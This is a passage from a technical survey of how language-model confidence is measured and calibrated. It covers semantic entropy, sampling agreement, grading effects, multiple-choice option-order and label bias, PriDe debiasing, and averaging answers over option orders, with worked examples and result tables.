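Length lowers the probability further. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report responses that averaged 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems and 2,403 on graduate-level science questions. If every token had a probability of 0.99, the product of the token probabilities would be 0.06 for the shorter response and about 3 in 100 billion for the longer one. Müller and colleagues also tried a more refined product, which scores each token by whether its likely alternatives agree with it or contradict it, but it still fell towards zero for both right and wrong answers.

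Length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean, removes the penalty for length, but probability is still split between different wordings of the same answer. In the table above, the normalised scores for a single fact range from 0.30 to 0.68. Normalisation also reduces the effect of the tokens that matter most on the score. If a model answers in a sentence of 20 tokens, with 0.30 on the decisive name and 0.99 on each of the others, the geometric mean is 0.93, whereas the same name as a one-token answer would score 0.30.

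Whether normalisation helps therefore depends on the answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) found that it greatly affected how well uncertainty predicted errors on CoQA, where reference answers vary in length, but had no effect on TriviaQA, where nearly all are a word or a short phrase. The paper adds that longer answers may really be more uncertain in some tasks, in which case normalisation discards information. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that normalisation works because tokenisers tend to make tokens about equally common, so the number of tokens roughly indicates how rare a wording is.

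### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues dealt with the wordings directly, by adding up the probabilities of all texts s that share a meaning c:

$$P(c \mid q) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid q)$$

For the Washington example, the sum is 1.00. From these sums they computed semantic entropy, which is low when one meaning dominates and high when several compete:

$$\text{SE}(q) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid q) \ln P(c \mid q)$$

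If a model is asked for the capital of France and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London", the entropy is 0.94. If it assigns the 0.4 to "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over texts is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings falls to 0.33 because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

Nobody can list every text a model might write, so the method works on a sample. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from OPT, a model with 30 billion parameters. They used a smaller model to check whether two answers implied each other in the context of the question, and grouped them together if they did. On 300 pairs checked by hand, the smaller model was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.79 and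 0.66 for counting the groups. On TriviaQA, the ten answers fell into 1.9 groups on average when OPT was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as arbitrary and incorrect outputs. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, so the method does not detect that error.

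Entropy ranks answers but isn't a probability of being right, so Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration using the share of their 50 sampled answers that fell in the largest group. They first reduced each answer to a short standard form, often using another model. In more than 650 experiments on two mathematics and two trivia datasets, base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident.

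The argument that log loss rewards calibration needs one more step here, because it has to cover whole meanings and not just single tokens. Suppose a base model gives its "Paris" wordings a total probability of 0.7, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each wording by r = 0.643 and rescaling brings the total to 0.6. Since the model writes one token at a time, it would have to multiply the probability of each possible next token t by

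$$1 - (1 - r)\,g(t)$$

where g(t) is the chance that the answer will mean "Paris" if t comes next. For the token "Paris", g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. For "London", g is 0 and the factor is 1. For "It's", which leaves the matter open, g is 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. The correction is easy to learn only if the model can tell from the start where each opening is likely to lead. That is plausible for a capital city and implausible for a problem that takes ten steps to solve.

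Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics. They trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. The test needs no answer key because the add-on predicts the model's answers, whether or not they are correct.

Müller and colleagues applied grouping to long answers in science and mathematics, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. They sampled ten responses per prompt and counted how many reached the same conclusion. Higher agreement was associated with higher accuracy across models and datasets. Stated confidence showed no such relation in the instruction-tuned models, and P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right.

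These good results for instruction-tuned models that reason seem to conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, though the measures used may explain part of the difference. Müller and colleagues summarise each calibration curve by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be nearly perfect even if the model is overconfident by the same amount in every bin. They also had the model judge each multiple-choice option in a separate prompt, so only their arithmetic items had fully free-form answers. They say that agreement misleads when the model repeats an error in every sample, when a question has more than one reading, or when the grouping itself contains mistakes.

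Small samples inflate the share of the most common answer. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one takes up 62% of ten samples on average, although its true probability is 50%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing the answer on one batch of samples and measuring its share on another. This share was better calibrated than stated confidence in the large majority of cases, across five commercial models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families and three free-form datasets, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. The advantage of grouping therefore extends to recent frontier models, though it requires many samples per question.

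### Questions with several right answers

Grouping sampled answers by meaning assumes that two answers with different meanings can't both be correct. If a model is asked to name a painkiller for a headache, 12 of 20 samples might be ibuprofen, 6 acetaminophen and 2 something wrong. Then 90% of the samples are correct, but the most common answer makes up only 60% of them. Grouping paraphrases won't merge the two drugs, because they are different answers.

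Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. They kept the difficulty comparable by using the same templates and varying details such as the range of years in which someone won a prize. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, in per cent:

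| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Token probability, length-normalised | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rises by 14 percentage points while every confidence score falls. Agreement goes from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. Stated confidence falls so little that it still exceeds accuracy by 31 points, down from 47, and it looks better calibrated only because the questions became easier. Agreement falls by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 6 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang, Ni and colleagues suspect that the larger model knows more of the right answers and so alternates among them.

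Their remedy adds up the token probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only the top answer's probability. This assumes that wrong answers are scattered and individually improbable. But a model that splits its probability between one right and one wrong answer would get the same high total as a model that splits it between two right ones.

### What the grader accepts

Lettered answers can be graded by comparing letters, but when the model writes its own answer, measured accuracy and therefore calibration error depend partly on the grading rule. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 answers to trivia and multi-step factual questions. They compared these verdicts with those of exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals a listed reference. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and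 accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

Accuracy on these answers is 82% by human judgement and 48% by exact match. A model that gave each answer a confidence of 0.82 would be calibrated on average under human judgement but overconfident by 0.34 under exact match. Accepting any answer that contains a reference answer reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but added two wrongful acceptances.

A language model judge that sees only the reference list can still mark correct answers wrong. Feng and colleagues tested judges on 26 other answers that were wrong according to the references but that people found factually right. Judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Strict grading makes free-form confidence look worse than it is, and can also reverse which of two confidence scores looks better.

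### The same questions with and without options

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) compares the two formats most directly. Six models answered SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, which were chosen to be hard, and stated their confidence. They answered each question once in free form and once by choosing among the right answer and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini, in shuffled order. GPT-4o mini also graded the answers, and its grades agreed substantially with those of human graders on a small sample.

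GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, which looks like a striking improvement in the model's judgement of itself. Its accuracy, however, rose from 35% to 73%. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so the change in mean confidence equals the rise in accuracy minus the fall in ECE:

| Model | Accuracy, free-form | Accuracy, options | Rise | ECE, free-form | ECE, options | Fall | Implied change in confidence |
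|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.351 | 0.734 | 0.383 | 0.450 | 0.037 | 0.413 | −0.030 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.204 | 0.654 | 0.450 | 0.612 | 0.165 | 0.447 | +0.003 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.085 | 0.474 | 0.390 | 0.750 | 0.320 | 0.430 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.056 | 0.446 | 0.391 | 0.799 | 0.367 | 0.432 | −0.041 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.048 | 0.440 | 0.392 | 0.810 | 0.361 | 0.449 | −0.057 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.055 | 0.456 | 0.401 | 0.799 | 0.367 | 0.432 | −0.031 |

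On average, ECE fell by 0.434 and accuracy rose by 0.401, so higher accuracy accounts for about 92% of the drop in ECE. Mean confidence seems to have stayed near 0.8 in both formats. That was far too high when GPT-4o answered 35% of questions correctly, but about right when it answered 73% correctly.

This inference assumes that underconfident bins hold few answers. That is fairly safe for free-form answers, because accuracy was so low that almost any stated confidence exceeded it. It is less certain with options, since Chhikara notes that the models sometimes underestimated their accuracy when they stated 20% to 40% confidence. ECE only limits how far mean confidence can be from accuracy, so GPT-4o's mean confidence with options could be anywhere from 0.697 to 0.771, which means it could have fallen by 0.03 to 0.10. Even a fall of 0.10 is about a quarter of the rise in accuracy.

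A second complication is that Gemma 2 left 33% of the free-form questions unanswered and GPT-4o left 8%, whereas every model left less than 2% unanswered when given options. Unanswered questions count as failures in the accuracies above. If Chhikara computed ECE only on answered questions, the matching accuracies are somewhat higher, and the implied falls in confidence range from 0.01 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.07 for Llama 3. Chhikara can't have included unanswered questions with a confidence of zero, at least for Gemma 2, because its ECE would then be at most 0.61, and the reported value is higher.

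The options made the questions easier partly by allowing guesses. If GPT-4o had kept its 35% and guessed at random on the rest, it would have reached 51%, and Llama 3.1 would have reached 29% in the same way. Both did much better, so they must also have recognised right answers that they couldn't produce or ruled out some wrong ones. Occasionally, options led models to miss questions they had answered correctly in free form. This happened on about 9% of the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly (137 questions) and about 30% of those Llama 3 had (62 questions). Chhikara concludes that larger models are more easily distracted, because these losses make up a larger share of the changes for GPT-4o (8%) than for Llama 3 (4%), but that comparison doesn't account for GPT-4o having far more right answers to lose.

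Michael and colleagues found independently that stated confidence responds weakly to difficulty. They asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and computed the true chance from US life tables. They then measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty and 0 means that it responds fully. The slope was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.60 for GPT-4o. It averaged 0.17 for five reasoning models, so providing answer options might change the confidence of such models more than it did for the six models Chhikara tested.

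The accuracy gap persists in newer systems. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same news questions to six commercial chatbots in both formats, which gave 850 pairs. Accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70% to 71% without, depending on the grader. The study didn't measure confidence, but if the chatbots' confidence stayed the same, removing the options would raise their measured overconfidence by about 0.16.

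### Rating the question or the answer

Whether the model should be asked to rate the question or its own answer may also depend on the format. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt asking how uncertain the model is about the question as a whole with a prompt asking how confident it is in its particular answer. On average, rating the question gave a lower ECE on free-form datasets, while rating the answer gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC on multiple-choice datasets. Zong and colleagues suggest that a free-form question has so many possible answers that its overall difficulty is the better guide, whereas a short list lets the model eliminate options and judge the one that remains.

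Their detailed results are less tidy. Each cell gives the ECE for rating the question and then for rating the answer:

| Model | ComparisonQA (multiple choice) | StrategyQA (yes/no) | MATH-Perturb (free-form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.089 / 0.036 | 0.079 / 0.103 | 0.521 / 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.224 / 0.195 | 0.283 / 0.226 | 0.587 / 0.609 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 0.331 / 0.326 | 0.247 / 0.261 | 0.473 / 0.480 |

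The pattern holds for all three models in the first and last columns, but on the yes/no questions it holds only for Qwen2.5. On the free-form mathematics problems, rating the question improves ECE by at most 0.022, a difference that a different choice of bins could produce. AUROC on these problems is higher for GPT-4o when it rates the question (0.695 against 0.683) and for Qwen2.5 when it rates the answer (0.571 against 0.525). ECE is about 0.5 with both prompts. Some of that error may come from the grading, since Zong and colleagues used exact match for free-form answers, and a mathematical result can take several equivalent forms.

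## Effects of option labels, order and wording

If George Washington moves from option B to option A in a question about the first US president, the probability that a model gives him should move with his name. Often only part of the probability moves. The model may favour the token "B" or the second position in the list, regardless of which answer is there. Researchers call either tendency selection bias. A model may also favour an option for its content, for instance because Obama's name appeared more often in its training data than the other names. Reordering the options doesn't cancel this preference, because it stays with the name.

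### How much the order matters

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT were both notably sensitive to option order on five sets of questions. In the same year, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 other models. In one experiment they moved the right answer to the same letter on every MMLU question. These are some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

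| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon Instruct, 40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA's accuracy on the same questions and options varies by 27 points depending on the position of the correct answer. When the correct answer is always option A, LLaMA beats GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 14 points higher than LLaMA in the original order. The favoured letter differs between models, even between models of one family that share their training data, so how often each letter appears in that data can't fully explain the preference.

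One common measure of selection bias is the standard deviation of how often a model picks each letter. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that it is a product of two quantities, provided that every option appears equally often at every position:

$$\text{SD of letter rates} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the rates at which the model picks each letter on those questions. On the other questions, the chosen option appears under every letter equally often, so it adds no imbalance to the overall letter rates. Suppose 40% of questions flip, and on these the model picks A 40% of the time and the other letters 20% each. The skew is 0.087, but the standard deviation across all questions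 is only 0.035. The overall standard deviation can therefore be low even when many answers flip, if the flips favour no letter. Across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate followed accuracy and uncertainty, while the skew followed the model's prior preference for certain letters.

### Separating label from position

On 50 multiple-choice questions about research papers, the system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Because D was always the last option, these counts can't show whether the system was biased towards the letter D or the final position.

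Zheng and colleagues separated the options' labels from their positions in two ways. They shuffled the labels, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, and they removed the labels and had the model pick an option by its text. They measured bias as the standard deviation of recall across the options, where the recall of A is the share of questions the model gets right when the correct answer is at A. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, including the effects of some changes to the labels' style and the prompt's wording. ARC is a set of school science questions.

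| Prompt | MMLU: accuracy | ARC: accuracy | MMLU: bias | ARC: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A/B/C/D | 67.2 | 84.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| a/b/c/d | 67.0 | 83.1 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 1/2/3/4 | 65.8 | 82.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| (A)/(B)/(C)/(D) | 66.5 | 82.4 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Instruction to be unbiased | 66.3 | 84.2 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning first | 66.8 | 84.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Labels shuffled | 63.9 | 80.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
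| Labels removed | 66.7 | 84.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Zheng and colleagues found that shuffling the option labels, so that each appeared in every position, barely changed models' bias toward certain options, while removing the labels nearly eliminated it. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from a preference for certain label tokens, and that position has a smaller and less regular effect. The pattern was weaker in some models. LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B kept a pronounced bias without labels, and the bias of two Llama 2 models rose slightly on MMLU and ARC, possibly because their label and position preferences had partly cancelled each other. Removing the labels also changes the task, because the model must then write out an option or the evaluator must score each option's full text.

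In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) dispute the shuffling evidence. They shuffled options together with their labels in 11 models, and the change in bias varied so widely between models that they judged the test inconclusive. They then replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order. Accuracy fell in every model, and most models became more biased. Shuffling only the symbols or only the option texts changed the bias unpredictably. They could not say how much each cause contributes.

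Later work has found cases in which an option's position has a stronger effect than its label. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that on legal questions the bias was "positional first and token-dependent second". In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) separated position and letter preferences in Laya, a small decision model that scores all the options in one pass. They gave it several options with identical descriptions and assigned the letters to positions at random, so any difference in probability had to come from the position or the letter. The two preferences were about equally strong with three options, but the position preference was clearly stronger with twelve, where the most favoured position got 18% of the probability and the least favoured got 4%. The relative strength of the two preferences thus seems to depend on the model and the number of options.

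Instructions do little to reduce either preference. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly slightly increased its bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found position bias in all eight decision models it used to compare pairs of responses, although every prompt told them to ignore the order. Small wording changes elsewhere in the prompt seem to matter less. The ranking of the models hardly changed when Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject's name or replaced "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:".

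### Dividing out the prior

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), treats label and position together. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of a prior for that letter and a content term for the option it labels. For letter i, question q and an order I that puts option $o_{I(i)}$ at that letter,

$$P_{\text{observed}}(i \mid q, I) = \frac{1}{Z_{q,I}} \, P_{\text{prior}}(i \mid q) \, P_{\text{content}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q)$$

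where Z rescales the products to add up to 1. Since A always comes first in the prompt, its prior includes any preference for the first position. The method needs no view on which cause is at work.

Under the formula, the ratio of two letters' probabilities equals the ratio of their content terms times the ratio of their priors. If a model is split 50/50 on the content of the options at A and B, but its prior for A is four times its prior for B, the letter probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. A reader who sees only these numbers will think the model is fairly sure.

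To estimate the prior, one rotates the options so that each appears once at each letter. Taking logarithms and averaging over the n orders gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_I \ln P_{\text{observed}}(i \mid q, I) = \ln P_{\text{prior}}(i \mid q) + C$$

C contains the average log content term of all the options and the average of −ln Z. Both are the same for every letter, so C disappears when one exponentiates the left side and rescales the results to add up to 1:

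$$P_{\text{prior}}(i \mid q) = \text{softmax}_i\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_I \ln P_{\text{observed}}(i \mid q, I)\right)$$

As an invented example, suppose a model is torn over the capital of Australia. Its content terms are 0.45 for Sydney, 0.45 for Canberra and 0.05 each for Melbourne and Perth, and its prior favours A four to one over each other letter. The four rotations then produce these letter probabilities:

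| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney 0.766 | Canberra 0.191 | Melbourne 0.021 | Perth 0.021 |
| 2 | Canberra 0.766 | Melbourne 0.021 | Perth 0.021 | Sydney 0.191 |
| 3 | Melbourne 0.174 | Perth 0.043 | Sydney 0.391 | Canberra 0.391 |
| 4 | Perth 0.174 | Sydney 0.391 | Canberra 0.391 | Melbourne 0.043 |
| Geometric mean | 0.365 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Estimated prior | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

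The model appears 77% sure of Sydney in the first order and 77% sure of Canberra in the second. The correction uses no answer key. Dividing the first row by the prior gives 1.34, 1.34, 0.15 and 0.15, and rescaling these values recovers the content terms of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. If the content terms are calibrated, the model is right on 45% of such questions, so its letter probability of 0.77 was too high by 0.32.

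Rotating every question would cost four passes through the model instead of one. PriDe therefore rotates a small sample, averages the priors, and divides the same average out of every other question:

$$P_{\text{content}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q) \propto \frac{P_{\text{observed}}(i \mid q, I)}{\bar{P}_{\text{prior}}(i)}$$

With a 5% sample and four options, this method takes an average of 1.15 passes per question. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it reduced selection bias and usually raised accuracy a little. It mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, and the new answer was typically one of the model's original top two.

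A shared prior works only if the model prefers the same letters on different questions. Zheng and colleagues found that these preferences were moderately similar across subjects, but LLaMA 30B switched from avoiding C to favouring it when five worked examples were added to the prompt. The prior therefore has to be re-estimated when the prompt changes.

In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) report that the method failed when they applied it to positions in a decision model they had trained. The gap between average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every order tested grew from 10.4 to 12.5 percentage points. Most of the increase came from three small datasets, where the estimated prior was probably noisy, but the correction did not help on MMLU either (9.1 before and 9.3 after). Liu and colleagues infer that the order effects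 mostly differed from question to question. The product formula can't represent such effects. For example, a model might be more likely to choose Canberra when it comes straight after Sydney.

### Uncertain answers flip most

If the product formula holds, an answer can flip only when the ratio between the two highest content terms is smaller than the largest ratio between two letters' priors. A four-to-one prior determines the answer to the question about Australia, but it can't outweigh a content term of 0.97 against 0.01 for each rival. Even if the option with the 0.97 term were labelled B, its letter probability would be 0.94.

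Khan and L measured this relation in Laya. They showed it 951 questions with three, five or twelve options, and rotated or shuffled the options. They then sorted the questions into thirds by the model's average confidence across the orders:

| Confidence | Questions whose answer changed at least once |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | 53.9% |
| Middle third | 15.8% |
| Highest third | 7.6% |

Khan and L found that 25.8% of questions got a different answer under at least one ordering of the options. Measured against an answer key from another language model, accuracy was 41.6% on these questions and 78.6% on the rest, so low confidence, unstable answers and errors tend to occur together. About a third of the questions were in languages that the model handles badly, and without these the flip rate was 19.7%. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, found that reordering changed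 6.75% of predictions in a version of Laya trained for its task. That figure counts each reordering separately, so it isn't directly comparable with Khan and L's.

Models that generate text also change their answers more often when the options are reordered if their letter probabilities show a small margin between the top two options. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested two small Qwen3 models on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. On the questions with the smallest margins, the 0.6-billion-parameter model gave different answers in 72% of pairs of orders, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model in 70%. The rates fell to 0% and 2% on the questions with the largest margins. They note that the relation is partly true by construction, because a small shift is enough to reverse a small margin.

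High confidence is weaker evidence of a stable belief when a model strongly prefers one option letter. Khan and colleagues also compressed the smaller model by storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. It then answered A 78% of the time and its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 35.1%, but its preference for A kept its mean confidence at 0.68. The AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.56, so the letter probabilities barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

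Stronger models can be much more stable. Gemma 4 31B flipped on at most 2.4% of questions in three of Khan and L's test sets, where its accuracy was at least 96%. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found a clear preference for early options only in the weakest of the models it used to check answers about videos. Across ten configurations, less accurate models were more biased (the rank correlation between bias and accuracy was −0.954), but there was no trend among the capable models alone.

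Order effects return with harder questions and longer lists of options. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, Liu and colleagues found that ten decision models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy when an answer had to be right in every order tested. On a task that involved classifying requests, OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% with 4 options and 55.8% with 151. Part of that increase arises because Liu and colleagues tested as many orders as there were options, and each additional order is another chance to fail.

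### Averaging over orders

The most direct remedy is to ask the question in several orders and average the probabilities that each option receives:

$$\bar{P}(o_j \mid q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_I P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter of } o_j \text{ in } I \mid q, I)$$

In the invented example, Sydney's average is (0.766 + 0.191 + 0.391 + 0.391) / 4 = 0.435. Canberra's is the same, and both are slightly below the content term of 0.45. A geometric mean, rescaled so that the options add up to 1, would give exactly 0.45, because each option's product contains every letter's prior once.

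Averaging across orders also lowers confidence unless the same option is the most probable in every order. Otherwise, the highest average is less than the average of the highest probabilities. In the example, the top letter's probability averages 0.579, but no city averages more than 0.435, because the top letter doesn't always stand for the same city. This disagreement can't be seen from a single order.

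The effect on calibration can be large, as Khan and colleagues found when they averaged four rotations:

| Model | Orders | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1 | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 4 | 0.579 | 0.547 | 0.032 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 1 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 4 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.084 | 0.796 |
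| Qwen3, 0.6B, in 4 bits | 1 | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B, in 4 bits | 4 | 0.391 | 0.477 | 0.087 | 0.658 |

For the uncompressed 0.6-billion-parameter model, ECE fell by 0.150. Lower confidence accounts for 0.097 of that and higher accuracy for 0.053. A fitted temperature could also have lowered the confidence, so the gains in accuracy and AUROC are better evidence that the extra orders added information. The AUROC gains are modest except in the compressed model, which had the strongest letter preference. Averaging could make calibration worse for an underconfident model. The version of Laya that Nandakishore tested had a mean confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767, and averaging can't raise its confidence.

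Each order requires another pass through the model. Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have over 3.6 million, so researchers usually use only the n rotations of a list of n options, or a random sample of orders. In Liu and colleagues' decision model, averaging 2, 4 and 8 random orders reduced the gap from 10.4 percentage points to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 respectively. On MMLU-Pro, the full set of rotations left a larger gap (8.7) than eight random orders (7.8), possibly because rotations leave most options with the same neighbours. With 151 options, using every rotation raised the median response time from 41 milliseconds to almost 4.8 seconds.

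A model's design can make such averaging unnecessary. In what Liu and colleagues call tree attention, each option can attend to the question but not to the other options, and all options start at the same position number, so their order has no effect on the answer. The version they trained this way matched the ordinary version's average accuracy of 67.9%. Khan and L adapted Laya to a similar layout, which cut its flip rate from 25.8% to 0.5%. The model still preferred some option names when the descriptions were identical.

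Averaging can't correct an error that the model makes in every order. For Laya, a confidence-weighted vote over an average of 4.1 orders raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%, because most of its errors were the same in every order. If a model's content term is 0.70 for Sydney and 0.20 for Canberra, averaging over rotations of the cities will still favour Sydney. Ok and colleagues found that combining orders lowers the flip rate partly by settling on the same wrong option. A stable answer therefore shows that the option letters didn't determine it, but not that it is correct.

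### Preference for popular names

An attraction to familiar names would produce errors of this consistent kind. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, built questions about people, places and other named things, and scored each option's popularity from its Wikipedia page views. They kept each question and its right answer but changed the distractors. These are accuracies, in per cent, on questions that require combining several facts:

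| Model | Random distractors | All more popular than the answer | One very popular, two moderately | All less popular than the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 34.8 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 26.1 | 31.0 |

When every distractor was more popular than the answer, these models' accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points, and Gemma's rose by 4.3. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that world-famous names with little connection to the question are easy to rule out. Combining one very popular distractor with two moderately popular ones lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Larger models lost accuracy when all the distractors were more popular than the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. The preference for famous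 names seems real, but how much it lowers accuracy depends on the model and on how well the names fit the question.

Abdallah and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between being right and the popularity of the chosen option. In their design, every distractor is more popular than the right answer, so every error is a choice of a more popular option. Even a model that guessed would therefore show a strong negative correlation.

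Their result on confidence has a similar weakness. Pooled over 22 models, mean confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. Only about 4% of the right answers in this dataset were in the most popular group, so a famous choice was likely to be wrong, and nothing in the prompt indicated this. The finding does show that letter probabilities don't indicate when someone has filled a list with famous wrong names.

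PriDe changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.9 points on the questions with only popular distractors. It estimates only a preference for option letters, so it treats a preference for a name as part of the model's belief about the answer. Abdallah and colleagues' correction lowers the probability of popular options by an amount fitted on questions with known answers. It raised accuracy on the same questions by 21 to 34 points for four models, and cut Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.194 to 0.064 on another dataset built the same way. But the right answer was always the least popular option on these questions, so always choosing the least famous name would have scored 100%.

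## Option probabilities depend on the other options listed

The probability a model gives an option depends on the other options listed, as well as on the option's own letter and position. The same answer can get a low probability when listed with a strong alternative and a high one when listed with weak alternatives, even though its truth hasn't changed.

### Ranking options and judging each one

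A letter probability ranks an option against the others listed, whereas a true/false judgement concerns that option alone. Suppose a model judges three candidates for the winner of an obscure award one at a time, and someone then rescales its judgements to add up to 1:

| Candidate | Judged alone | Rescaled over all three | Rescaled without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.22 | – |
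| C | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The model gives each candidate less than a 50% chance of having won, yet rescaling makes it look fairly confident in A, and more so once B is removed. The separate judgements total 0.45, which leaves a 55% chance that the winner isn't on the list. Rescaling discards that 55%. Even judgements of 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005 would give A a rescaled probability of 0.90, because the other two are so much lower.

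The rescaled figure is a correct answer to a narrower question:

$$P(\text{A is right} \mid \text{a listed option is right}) = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05} = 0.67$$

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a set of consistency tests for decision models, defines the output of a choice question as a distribution over the options given that one of them is the answer.

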